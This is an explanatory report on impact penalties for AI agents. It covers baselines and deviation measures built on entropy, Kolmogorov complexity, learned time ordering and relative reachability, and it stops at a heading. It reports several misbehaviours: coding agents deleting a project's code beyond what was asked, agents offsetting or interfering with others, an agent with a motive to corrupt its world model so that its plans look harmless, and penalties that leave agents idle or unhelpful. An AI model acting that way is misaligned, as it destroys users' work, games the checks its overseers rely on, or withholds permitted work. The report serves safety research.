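# Which Kinds of Environmental Change Count as Damage for an Impact-Averse Agent

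## The problem: telling damage from harmless change

An impact-averse agent is an artificial agent that is penalized for changing its environment more than its task requires. AI safety researchers proposed the penalty to guard against these unnecessary changes, which they call side effects. Much of their work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, illustrates side effects with two robots. One breaks a vase in its path while carrying boxes. This is a side effect, because the robot could easily have gone around the vase. The other breaks some eggs to make an omelette, which is not a side effect because the task requires it.

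To penalize an agent for its impact, a designer needs a measure of how much the agent has changed its environment, and a good measure is hard to find. Burning the last copy of a book and warming the air in a room both disturb a great many atoms, but only burning the book does damage that anyone would mind. Researchers have looked for one in thermodynamics, the theory of planning, and algorithmic information theory, which studies how long a description an object needs.

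### Why designers cannot list what to protect

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can foresee every such disruption. More generally, an agent rewarded for only one aspect of a large environment is indifferent to the rest, so it will accept major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on its task.

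*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the reward a designer would ideally write into a part for the task and a part for the environment. The task part is comparatively easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part is harder because it has to cover everything else that might happen. The paper connects this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state what an action leaves unchanged.

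*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says that writing out all the constraints by hand is laborious and the result is brittle. Arbital's *Low impact* argues that no short rule generates the list of variables that matter, because that list depends on complicated facts about human values. A list of forbidden effects also fails once the agent becomes able to affect things that nobody thought to include. Impact penalties rest on the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simpler core than "have no bad effects", and so would be easier for a designer to state or an agent to learn. Amodei and colleagues expect a general penalty to help because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want, so disruptions will be bad on average.

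*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing a filesystem. It analysed the impact of 207 of these, in which someone had confirmed harm or demonstrated an attack. Unwanted writing, such as replacing real source code with placeholders, made up 44%, and deletion 39%. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were beyond recovery, 29% took substantial effort to fix and 31% were easy to fix. People tend to report accidents and not uneventful sessions, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen. They do show that the same kind of operation can do very different amounts of harm, since a deleted file may be restored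 in a minute or lost permanently.

### The penalty and its parts

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward in a form that most later proposals share:

total reward = r − β · d(s, b)

The term r is the reward for the task. The state s is the actual state of the world, and the baseline state b is the state it is compared with. The deviation measure d expresses their difference as a number, and the weight β sets how large a penalty the agent receives for it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed the same structure earlier, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. As a precaution, they added that the task reward should have an upper bound that the agent can approach fairly easily, so that no reward is ever large enough to justify an enormous penalty.

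The weight on the deviation penalty determines whether the robot spares the vase but still breaks the eggs. Suppose that walking through the vase gains the robot 1 point of reward, that making the omelette gains it 50, and that the broken vase and the broken eggs each give a deviation of 0.1. With a weight of 100, either breakage carries a penalty of 10 points, so the robot walks around the vase and still makes the omelette. Any weight between 10 and 500 gives this result. Below 10 the robot breaks the vase, and above 500 it doesn't make the omelette.

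Real designers do not know these limits. They can begin with a very high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a step of fixed size may jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Even a penalty aimed at the right target can make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built on language models did favours for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty on the harmful favours cut the rate of harm among "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%). The experimenters already knew which harm to penalise, whereas a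 general deviation measure has to work without that knowledge.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) splits the design of an impact-averse agent into three problems: the baseline, the measure of impact, and the world model the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. The world model matters because small causes can have large and unforeseeable effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein would still count the breakfast as low impact because nobody could have predicted the result, so they compare the probabilities of outcomes before the event. Naiff and Goel also worry that an agent that computes its impact with its own world model has a motive to corrupt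 that model so that its plans appear harmless.

The three common baselines each have a known fault. The simplest is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. An agent with this baseline is penalized for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. In a test environment of Krakovna and colleagues, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. The inaction baseline is the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing from the start. It removes the reason to interfere but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have come about had the agent skipped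 only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each action and gains nothing by undoing it later. This baseline requires a forecast of delayed effects, and it fails where doing nothing is dangerous. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty.

The rest of this report is about the deviation measure, which is chosen separately from the baseline. A good baseline identifies which changes the agent caused, but not which of them matter. Krakovna notes that a plain distance from the default outcome penalizes saving a vase as much as breaking one. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller will prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight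 doesn't fix this, because a high weight stops the plant and a low one allows the toxic release.

Two well-known measures depend on what the agent could still do. Relative reachability counts the states that the agent can no longer reach, and attainable utility compares how well it could pursue various goals. Measures from algorithmic information theory depend on the state itself. Logical depth, for example, is how long a computer needs to produce the state from a near-shortest description.

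### States as strings of bits

To apply that theory, one first writes the state of the world, or part of it, as a string of zeros and ones. This is trivial for a disk. For a deck of 52 cards, one can number all the possible orders and write down the number of the current order, which takes 226 bits. For a physical system such as a gas, one divides the possible positions and velocities into very small steps and records which step each particle is in. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) credits the physicist Charles Bennett with proposing to encode a physical state this way and use the complexity of the resulting string as the state's entropy.

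Amodei and colleagues observe that the choice of encoding can determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Similarly, a book encoded as a string of letters is all text, but in a string that records every atom of the paper, the text takes up a tiny share of the bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a program of a few dozen characters can print it. A thousand identical copies of a novel are hardly more complex than one copy, because the program needs only the novel and an instruction to repeat it. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves that the choice of computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The definition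 sets no limit on running time, so the shortest program counts even if it takes a billion years to print x.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the smallest number of bits a program needs in order to print x if it can also read a second string, y. Shen explains it through a message to a friend, which can be shorter if she already has a string similar to the one you want to send. Suppose x is a novel of a million characters and y is the same novel with one misprint. To turn y into x, the program needs the position of the misprint, which takes 20 bits, and the correct letter, which takes a few more. Including the instructions, K(x|y) is therefore a few dozen bits, while K(x) is millions of bits. If y is instead an unrelated telephone directory, K(x|y) is close to K(x).

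Most strings are incompressible, meaning that they have no description much shorter than themselves. The standard example is a typical run of coin tosses. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives a short proof by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings to describe them. At least half of all n-bit strings therefore cannot be shortened by more than one bit, and at least three quarters cannot be shortened by more than two. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten.

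This result rules out the most obvious use of K in an impact penalty. A file of coin tosses has higher complexity than a novel of the same length, because the novel contains repeated words, grammar and other regularities that a program can use. An agent penalized for lowering the complexity of its surroundings could overwrite every novel with noise and receive no penalty.

Coarse-graining can keep noise out of the comparison by grouping detailed states into cells and treating all states in a cell as the same. For example, one might describe the air in a room by the average temperature of each cubic metre and ignore the individual molecules. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) builds on a definition by the computer scientist Péter Gács that combines coarse-graining with the previous idea. He defines the algorithmic entropy of a state as, roughly, the number of bits a fixed computer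 needs to identify the cell containing that state.

Armstrong and Levinstein apply coarse-graining directly to impact in a scheme they call "twenty billion questions". They would describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that match on all these quantities count as equivalent, and the agent has a low impact if its existence hardly changes the probability of any set of equivalent worlds.

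The result then depends on how one draws the cells. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's objection to the natural choice of large physical objects. An AI's actions might push the Earth very slightly off balance and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. The death of every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. Cells can also be too coarse where fine detail matters. Averaging over cubic metres rightly removes the random motion of the air, but it also removes the print on every page in the room.

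### Six test changes

Six small changes make it possible to compare deviation measures on equal terms:

1. The agent burns the only copy of a book.
2. The agent burns one of a thousand copies of a book.
3. The agent reshuffles a shuffled deck of cards.
4. The agent moves furniture across a room.
5. The agent warms a room's air by one degree.
6. The agent encrypts a disk and destroys the key.

Assume that no task required any of these six changes and that none would have happened without the agent, so all are side effects under the inaction baseline. Nobody has scanned the single book or backed up the disk. Nobody was using the cards or had noted their order, and the furniture arrives intact.

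Most people would call the first and the last of these damage. The first destroys the only copy of a text. The last leaves the disk working and holding as many bits as before, but its owner has lost everything on it. In a strict sense the contents survive, since a short program with the right key would restore them, but the key is typically 256 bits long and nobody can try all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Burning one copy in a thousand is hardly damage, because someone loses a cheap object and the text survives in 999 other places.

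The remaining three are harmless for different reasons. Reshuffling the deck destroys the old order for good, since nobody wrote it down, but one random order is as useful as another. Two people can carry the furniture back in a few minutes, even though a measure based on how far matter travels would rate moving it several metres well above burning a page. Warming the air in a room of fifty cubic metres alters the motion of roughly 10²⁷ molecules, but they were already colliding at random, and the room soon cools again.

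The changes are most informative when compared in pairs. The two books burn in the same way and differ only in what exists elsewhere, so a measure based only on the site of the fire cannot distinguish them. The deck and the disk both end up in a state that looks random, but only the deck started in one.

These verdicts rest on common judgement, and circumstances can reverse them. The order of a deck of cards matters in the middle of a game, and a one-degree change in temperature may matter in an incubator. Writers on the subject disagree about whether any measure of impact can match such judgements without information about what people value.

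### What a good measure must do

A usable deviation measure has to meet four requirements. First, it must ignore noise, which means staying close to zero for the reshuffled deck and the warmed air. Every action disturbs countless particles. According to Arbital's entry, if the measure counts them all, every available action incurs the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which action the agent chooses. Lindner and colleagues find a similar problem in chaotic environments such as the weather. If the penalty has a high weight, the agent stays idle, because any movement changes the weather somewhere. A low weight lets the agent act, but the penalty then does little to prevent a hurricane if the measure cannot distinguish one from an ordinary change in the weather.

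The measure must also give a low value to easy rearrangement, such as moved furniture. Smoothing away fine detail removes noise but will not hide this kind of change, since anyone can see and describe the difference. The low value has to be based on something else, such as how little effort it takes to put the furniture back or how few words describe the move. A small penalty is enough, because an agent that incurs one for moving a chair will leave chairs alone unless it has a reason to move them, which is what most owners would want.

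The third requirement is to register lost structure in proportion to how much is lost. The only copy of the book and the encrypted disk should both score high, and one copy out of a thousand should score far lower. Proportion matters because an agent that has already incurred the largest possible penalty has no reason to avoid further harm. Krakovna and colleagues found this fault in an earlier measure, which gave an agent the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

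Finally, the agent must be able to compute the measure, or a reasonable approximation, before it acts. Kolmogorov complexity itself cannot be computed. Suppose some program could compute K(x) for every x. A second program could then go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. It would need only the first program, a few instructions and the number one billion, which takes about 30 bits to write. If the first program is of ordinary size, the second is far shorter than a billion bits. But by definition no program that short can print such a string, so the first program cannot exist.

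Compression software gives an upper limit on K(x), because a compressed file and its decompressor together describe x, but there may always be a shorter description. The gap can be large. If a disk held only zeros before it was encrypted, a short program containing the cipher, the key and the number of zeros could recreate its encrypted contents, but ordinary compression software could not compress them.

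## Entropy as a measure of damage

In physics, entropy rises when a vase breaks, a book burns or cream mixes into coffee. It roughly measures how many detailed states are compatible with what an observer can see. A designer could define the deviation measure as the amount by which the entropy of the actual state exceeds that of the baseline state, so the agent would not need a list of valuable objects.

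### Boltzmann entropy, Shannon entropy and K(x)

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, set out the main definitions side by side. Boltzmann entropy starts from a coarse-graining. If the cell that contains the present state holds W detailed states, the entropy is

S = k log W

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Taking logarithms to base 2 and leaving out the constant gives the entropy in bits. A shuffled deck can be in any of 52! orders, so its entropy is log₂(52!), or about 226 bits. If "in factory order" is a cell of its own, it holds a single order and its entropy is zero.

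Shannon entropy starts from probabilities. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

which is the average number of random bits needed to produce a sample. When W states are equally likely, H equals log₂ W, so the two definitions agree for an observer who knows the cell and nothing more. They differ for someone who has looked through the deck and memorized it. That person's Shannon entropy for the deck is zero, while its Boltzmann entropy is still 226 bits.

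K(x) is defined without cells or probabilities, but it is usually close to both the Boltzmann and Shannon entropies. A state can be described by naming its cell and then giving its number within the cell, which takes log₂ W bits. K(x) therefore exceeds the Boltzmann entropy by at most the length of the cell's description plus a few instructions. The counting argument for incompressible strings also applies inside a cell, so few of its states have a description much shorter than log₂ W bits. So for almost every state in an easily described cell, K(x) is close to the Boltzmann entropy. Similarly, Bennett notes in *Complexity in the Universe* that the average K(x) of samples from a simple distribution is close to its Shannon entropy. The exceptions are orderly states, such as the factory order of a deck of cards, which is one of 52! orders but which a very short program can print.

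### The case for entropy

Many kinds of damage raise entropy. The fragments of a vase can lie on the floor in far more ways than they can fit together. Burning turns paper into gas, whose molecules can be almost anywhere in the room. If someone reshelves a sorted library of 1,000 books at random, the entropy of their order rises from zero to log₂(1000!), about 8,500 bits.

Entropy also helps explain why such damage is hard to undo. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem that the ratio of a process's probability to that of its exact reverse grows exponentially with the entropy the process produces. A process that produces ten bits of entropy is about a thousand times as likely as its reverse, and one that produces a hundred bits is about 10³⁰ times as likely.

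Some writers have gone further and made entropy the basis of ethics. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a study of possible extraterrestrial life, proposes a "thermoethics" that could apply to any living being. Its main principle is to minimize the total entropy of the universe. Three duties follow, in order of priority: not to destroy, to preserve and to create. On this view, lying is wrong because it gives someone useless or false data, and murder is wrong unless it prevents a greater disturbance.

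### Heat outweighs everything else

The first problem with using entropy to measure damage is numerical. A room of fifty cubic metres holds about 60 kilograms of air, which takes about 60,000 joules to warm by one degree. Dividing by the absolute temperature, 293 kelvins, gives an entropy rise of about 205 joules per kelvin. One bit is k ln 2, or 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so the air gains about 2 × 10²⁵ bits. Counting molecules gives the same answer: the room holds about 1.2 × 10²⁷ of them, and each gains (7/2) log₂(294/293), or 0.017 bits. In a sealed room, where the air cannot expand, the total is slightly lower, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ bits.

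A book of a million characters, at eight bits each, holds about 10⁷ bits of text. Measured by entropy, warming the room does as much damage as destroying the text of 2 × 10¹⁸ such books.

Burning the book scores higher than warming the room because of the heat it releases. Half a kilogram of paper releases about 8 million joules as it burns, which adds some 3 × 10²⁷ bits at room temperature. The text accounts for 10⁷ of these. A blank notebook of the same weight would score the same, and a litre of petrol about four times as much. Because every joule of heat released at room temperature adds about 3.6 × 10²⁰ bits, whatever produced it, a penalty on physical entropy is in practice a penalty on using energy.

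Bennett (2009), in *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past*, similarly compares the entropy the Earth exports with the information humans record. Each square metre of the Earth exports about 10³⁰ bits of entropy a year by radiating heat into space. Bennett puts the digital information that all of humanity records at about 10²¹ bits a year, a billionth as much.

Heat also undermines thermoethics. Freitas describes life as reducing the universe to order, but living things keep themselves in order by giving off heat, which raises total entropy. A person at rest emits about 100 watts of heat, as much in a day as the burning book. Taken literally, the principle of minimizing total entropy would count against staying alive.

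Damage sometimes lowers entropy. Freezing a live 100-gram fish kills it and removes roughly 10²⁵ bits of entropy from it. If the measure covers only the fish, an agent penalized for raising entropy receives no penalty. If it covers the whole kitchen, the agent is penalized because the freezer's waste heat adds more entropy than the fish loses, but the penalty would be about the same for making a similar weight of ice cubes. Arbital gives freezing all matter into stasis as an example of the strange outcomes that a naive impact measure might favour.

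As an example in the other direction, Bennett describes a bottle of sterile nutrient solution that turns into a bacterial culture if a single bacterium gets in. The growth is thermodynamically irreversible, like the breaking of a vase, but most people would call the culture more complex than the solution. Bennett concludes that entropy and related quantities measure a capacity for irreversible change and do not match intuitive judgements of complexity. He recommends logical depth instead.

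### The burned-book puzzle

Describing the world in the finest detail would not separate the loss of the text from the heat, because at that level the text is not lost. Bennett explains that a burned book's smoke, ash and heat together still hold its contents, for anyone able to examine them in perfect detail. If the laws of physics are reversible, two different states can never develop into the same state, so two books that differ in one word, burned in exactly the same way, must leave different smoke. Someone who knew the exact position and motion of every particle could run the laws backwards and read the text.

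Kolmogorov complexity gives the same result. If the room is a closed system, a program that prints its exact state before the fire can be turned into one that prints its exact state afterwards by adding the laws of physics and the elapsed time. The same works in reverse, so the two complexities differ by at most the length of these additions. Shannon entropy over exact states doesn't change, because reversible laws only move each probability from one state to another. An agent penalized for raising either quantity could therefore burn down a library with almost no penalty.

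The entropy rise of 3 × 10²⁷ bits appears only after someone groups the exact states into cells. The smoke from a novel and the smoke from a telephone directory then fall into the same cell, so the description no longer distinguishes them. Whether the fire destroyed anything therefore depends on how someone chooses to group the states, which is called the coarse-graining.

Aaronson and colleagues reply that this choice is less arbitrary than it seems, because two facts favour averaging over small regions of space. First, particles interact with others nearby. One could average over particles with similar momentum and ignore where they are, but there is no physical reason to do so. Second, large features are easier to observe than small ones, whether by eye or with a microscope.

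This is a good reason to reject bizarre coarse-grainings, but it does not determine how large the regions should be. Regions a tenth of a millimetre wide are small enough to capture the print on a page but too large to capture the data on a hard disk, and regions small enough for the disk also capture a great deal of dust. A suitable size explains why the text counts as lost, but the text still contributes only 10⁷ bits to a total of 3 × 10²⁷.

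Bennett looks for a physical boundary instead. Most of the information about a past event eventually leaves the Earth as thermal radiation, which nobody can overtake. Reflecting enough of it back to reconstruct a particular item would badly overheat the planet. Information can therefore be lost from the Earth without being lost from the universe, regardless of how anyone chooses the cells. Escape into space separates what people can recover from what they cannot, but most of what they cannot recover is of no interest to anyone. Bennett's examples of escaped information include where raindrops fell in past storms and the pattern of rice grains in that day's lunch, though lost classics of literature may have escaped too.

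Aaronson and colleagues raise a more basic objection to all these definitions. Boltzmann entropy, Shannon entropy and K(x) are highest for random objects, but a measure of interesting structure should be low for both random and simple objects. They therefore smooth a state before compressing it, so that random detail doesn't add to the result.

### Information ethics and the choice of order

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Information Ethics, Its Nature and Scope*, also treats entropy as evil, but writes that it is "most emphatically not" the physicists' concept. He uses the word for any destruction, corruption, pollution or depletion of informational objects, which include everything that exists, from paintings to stones. He holds that each has a minimal right to persist, which other considerations can override. He sets out four laws in rising order of moral value: not to cause entropy,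 to prevent it, to remove it, and to help informational objects flourish.

This avoids the problem of heat, since a warm room is no more corrupt than a cool one. But an agent would need to recognize corruption. Floridi and Sanders (1999), in *Entropy-based Information Ethics*, acknowledge that the notion risks becoming circular without a prior view of good and bad structure. The same change to a file store may be an improvement in one situation and the work of a virus in another. Floridi and Sanders ask the user to supply an "entropy structure", an ordering of the system's possible states from better to worse. For two computers exchanging messages, the ordering might rank states by how much data has become corrupt.

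Given this ordering, Floridi and Sanders formally define one action as more evil than another if, from every starting state, it leads to a state at least as high in the ordering. As a precaution, they count an action as evil if any instance of it is bad, and as good only if every instance is good. They present it as an advantage that subjective judgement enters only through the ordering, but designers of an impact penalty do not know how to write that ordering.

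### Learning the arrow of time

Rahaman and colleagues try to get an ordering from experience instead. They train a function h that assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for states that tend to come later. Vases break and do not mend themselves, so states with more broken vases should receive higher values. The training objective is

maximize: average of [h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)] + λ · T(h)

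where sₜ is the state at step t. The first term rewards any function that increases as time passes. The second, weighted by λ, keeps h from growing without limit, for example by subtracting the average squared change between steps. The agent's reward at each step then becomes

r − β · max(h(sₜ) − h(sₜ₋₁), 0)

so it pays for steps that raise h and gains nothing from steps that lower it.

In simple systems, the best h has an exact formula. If T penalizes the squared size of h, then h(x) is proportional to the probability that the system is in state x at the end of a run, minus the probability that it is there at the start. Suppose a system has two states and is equally likely to start in either. If it is equally likely to move in each direction, both states get the same value. If it can move only from the first to the second, the gap between the two values is as large as possible.

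This version can give two states the same value even when the step between them is irreversible. In a chain of four states that always runs from the first to the last, the two middle states get the same value because they are equally unlikely at the start and at the end. Penalizing changes in h along the way, instead of the size of h, gives four evenly spaced values.

The results also depend on whose behaviour supplies the training data. Rahaman and colleagues mention practitioners of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of their work, broken bowls come before intact ones, so h would give the broken bowls the better score. The researchers use an agent that acts at random because it is very unlikely to mend anything, but such an agent explores complicated environments badly.

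In the main experiment, a random agent wandered over a grid of 49 cells, about half of which held a vase that broke when the agent entered. A small neural network learned h from 4,096 runs of 128 steps. The value of h stayed level while the agent moved about and jumped by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one, which meets the requirement of proportion. An agent trained to reach a goal broke fewer vases with the penalty but also reached the goal less often. Some of that loss may have been unavoidable, because the layout did not guarantee a route free of vases.

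The method also worked in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. h rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall, but stayed level while the agent moved around in the open. The method did not work where every change was reversible. In a simulation of a car rolling in a valley without friction, the car rolled back and forth indefinitely and h was nearly flat. When the simulation included friction, h was highest with the car at rest at the bottom.

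To test the effect of noise, the researchers added an image of random pixels to each state. The jumps in h when vases broke remained clearly visible, because random pixels look the same early and late in a run. When they replaced the noise with a clock, h rose at every step, because a clock reading shows exactly which states come later, but most of the jumps were still visible. In *ICLR Rebuttals*, their replies to conference reviewers, they point out that methods based on prediction error have the opposite weakness, since random noise misleads them but a clock does not.

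Steady natural change has the same effect as a clock. In another experiment, tomato plants lost moisture whenever the agent was not watering them, and h rose as they dried. Because the penalty compares each state with the one before it, rather than with what would have happened anyway, an idle agent would be penalized for the drying too. It would therefore have a reason to interfere, as agents with a starting-state baseline do.

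*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates reversibility more directly. For each state-action pair, it keeps a running average of how often the agent returns to the same state within a fixed number of steps. This is simple to compute, but it doesn't correct for noise. An agent that reshuffles a deck will practically never see the old order again, so the action scores as almost completely irreversible. By contrast, h treats every order of a shuffled deck alike, since none is more likely at the end of a run than at the start.

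### Verdicts on the six changes

The table gives the approximate physical entropy that each change adds, and the result one would expect from h given how it is trained.

| Change | Physical entropy added, in bits | Expected change in h |
|---|---|---|
| Burning the only copy of a book | 3 × 10²⁷ | Rises |
| Burning one of a thousand copies | 3 × 10²⁷ | Rises by about as much |
| Reshuffling a shuffled deck | None in the order of the cards; about 10²¹ from the effort | None |
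| Moving furniture | 4 × 10²³ | Little, if training covered many layouts |
| Warming the air by one degree | 2 × 10²⁵ | Falls slightly, then recovers as the room cools |
| Encrypting a disk and destroying the key | 2 × 10²⁵ from running the disk; at most a few hundred in its contents | None, unless training included encryption |

The furniture figure assumes that the agent drags a 50-kilogram sofa five metres across the floor, which produces about 1,000 joules of heat. The disk figure assumes a drive that draws ten watts for an hour and a half. Encrypting the disk produces about as much entropy as warming the room, and a harmless pass over the same data would produce the same amount. No weight on the penalty could therefore stop the agent from encrypting the disk and still let it turn on the heating.

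Leaving out the heat gives the right answer for the deck but not for the disk. The order of the deck has an entropy of 226 bits both before and after the shuffle, so the measured change is zero. Encrypting the disk raises the complexity of its contents by at most the 256 bits of the key plus the length of a short program, because anyone with the original files and the key can compute the encrypted version. By this measure, losing everything on the disk is a change about as large as the entropy of one shuffled deck.

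The learned function h handles noise much better, and it would protect the only copy of the book. But it would protect each of a thousand copies just as strongly, because it learns to count broken things and gives no extra weight to the last copy. The disk is difficult because an agent that presses keys at random will almost never encrypt a disk and then destroy the key, so the training data has no examples from which h could learn that unreadable disks come later than readable ones.

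## Reachability and attainable goals as measures of damage

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Oregon State University and elsewhere built several deviation measures on the difference between changes that can be undone, such as moving furniture, and changes that can't, such as breaking a vase. Unlike entropy, which describes the state the agent leaves behind, these measures depend on what the agent could still do from that state, so disorder counts as damage only if it takes away an option.

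### Reversibility

The simplest version measures how hard it is to return from the actual state s to the baseline state b. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of the average of γᴺ

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.35. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Setting γ to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which is the probability that the agent ever reaches y.

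The deviation measure is then

d(s, b) = 1 − R(s; b)

so moving a chair scores close to 0 and breaking a vase scores 1. But 1 is also the highest possible score. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would count the same. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette incurs the full penalty with the first egg, and after that it has no reason to spare anything else. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect".

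The same problem appears in a small test world in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. But the longer route is also irreversible in the strict sense, because after pushing the box back the agent is on the other side of it. Both routes therefore score 1, and the agent takes the shorter one. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, this happened with all three common baselines.

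### Relative reachability

Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state, and not only at b:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here x runs over all states of the world, and |S| is the number of states. Each term measures how much harder x is to reach from s than from b. The maximum sets the term to zero when x has become easier to reach, so a gain in one state cannot cancel a loss in another. If γ is 1 and nothing happens by chance, d is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from b but cannot reach from s.

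Suppose a robot can stand on the left or the right of a room, and a vase in the room is intact or broken. The robot can break the vase from either side but cannot mend it. This gives four states in all. From "left, intact" the robot can reach all four, and from "left, broken" only two, so breaking the vase scores 2/4, or 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 the calculation is:

| State to reach | From "left, intact" | From "left, broken" | Loss |
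|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, intact | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Left, broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.475. Stepping to the right without touching the vase scores 0 without discounting and 0.0475 with it, a tenth of the score for the vase. Discounting therefore adds a small penalty for easy rearrangement.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which leaves out only the agent's latest action, calls for a correction. If that action put a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the moment of comparison and breaks only later. So the stepwise version lets both states run forward with the agent idle, and replaces each R with a weighted average over what follows:

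(1 − γ) · [R(s₀; x) + γ R(s₁; x) + γ² R(s₂; x) + …]

where s₀ is the present state and sₖ is the state after k idle steps. In a world where nothing moves by itself, as in the example of the robot and the vase, this average is simply R(s₀; x).

Adding up losses state by state is better than counting how many states remain reachable. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent breaks one vase but saves a second that would otherwise have broken. Two states are reachable whether or not the agent acts, so a simple count shows no change. Relative reachability gives 0.25, because the state in which only the first vase is intact has become unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues also reject empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future, because it too might not change if the agent swapped one object for another.

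The measured damage increases with each broken vase, but not in proportion. Each breakage halves the number of states that remain reachable, so the first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. Breaking ten vases gives a total of 0.999, only about twice the damage of breaking one, and the eleventh adds less than 0.0005.

### The vase and the dust

The same problem can be set up with a patch of dust in place of the vase. The dust lies in a certain pattern until the robot scuffs it, and the robot cannot restore the pattern. There are again four states, and scuffing makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5, the same as for the vase. With equal weights, relative reachability therefore doesn't distinguish the loss of structure from a change in noise.

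The problem is worse with real dust, because there is more of it. If the vase is in a room with ten specks, each of which the robot can permanently displace, then crossing the floor and displacing all ten makes 99.9% of the states unreachable, while breaking the vase makes only 50% unreachable. Once the robot has crossed the floor, breaking the vase adds less than 0.0005 to its penalty, because nearly all the states with an intact vase are already unreachable. This is another instance of the "what the hell effect", caused here by walking across a room.

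Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state's term, since people value access to some states far more than others, and learning the weights from human feedback. For large worlds, they also define a similarity-based version, in which reaching a state at distance δ from the target counts as e^(−δ) instead of zero. If two dust patterns are 0.01 apart and an intact vase and a broken one are 3 apart, the penalty is about 0.005 for scuffing one pattern into the other and about 0.48 for breaking the vase.

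A designer could also group states, treating those that differ only in their dust as one. The penalty is then 0.5 for the vase and zero for the dust. Grouping helps more here than it did for entropy, where the text of a burned book was still a negligible part of the total. Here each group counts once, however many arrangements of molecules it contains, so heat cannot outweigh everything else. Some grouping is necessary anyway, because an agent cannot aim for one exact arrangement of the air in a room. If each arrangement were a separate state, its discounted reachability would be practically zero both before and after the vase broke, and the penalty would disappear.

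All these remedies require someone to decide that dust does not matter. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) objects that relative reachability needs both a sensible way of representing the world and "a perfect distance metric", and that there may be no simple way to define either. The choice of metric matters a great deal, since swapping the distances of 0.01 and 3 in the example would make the dust count for far more than the vase.

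### Attainable utility preservation

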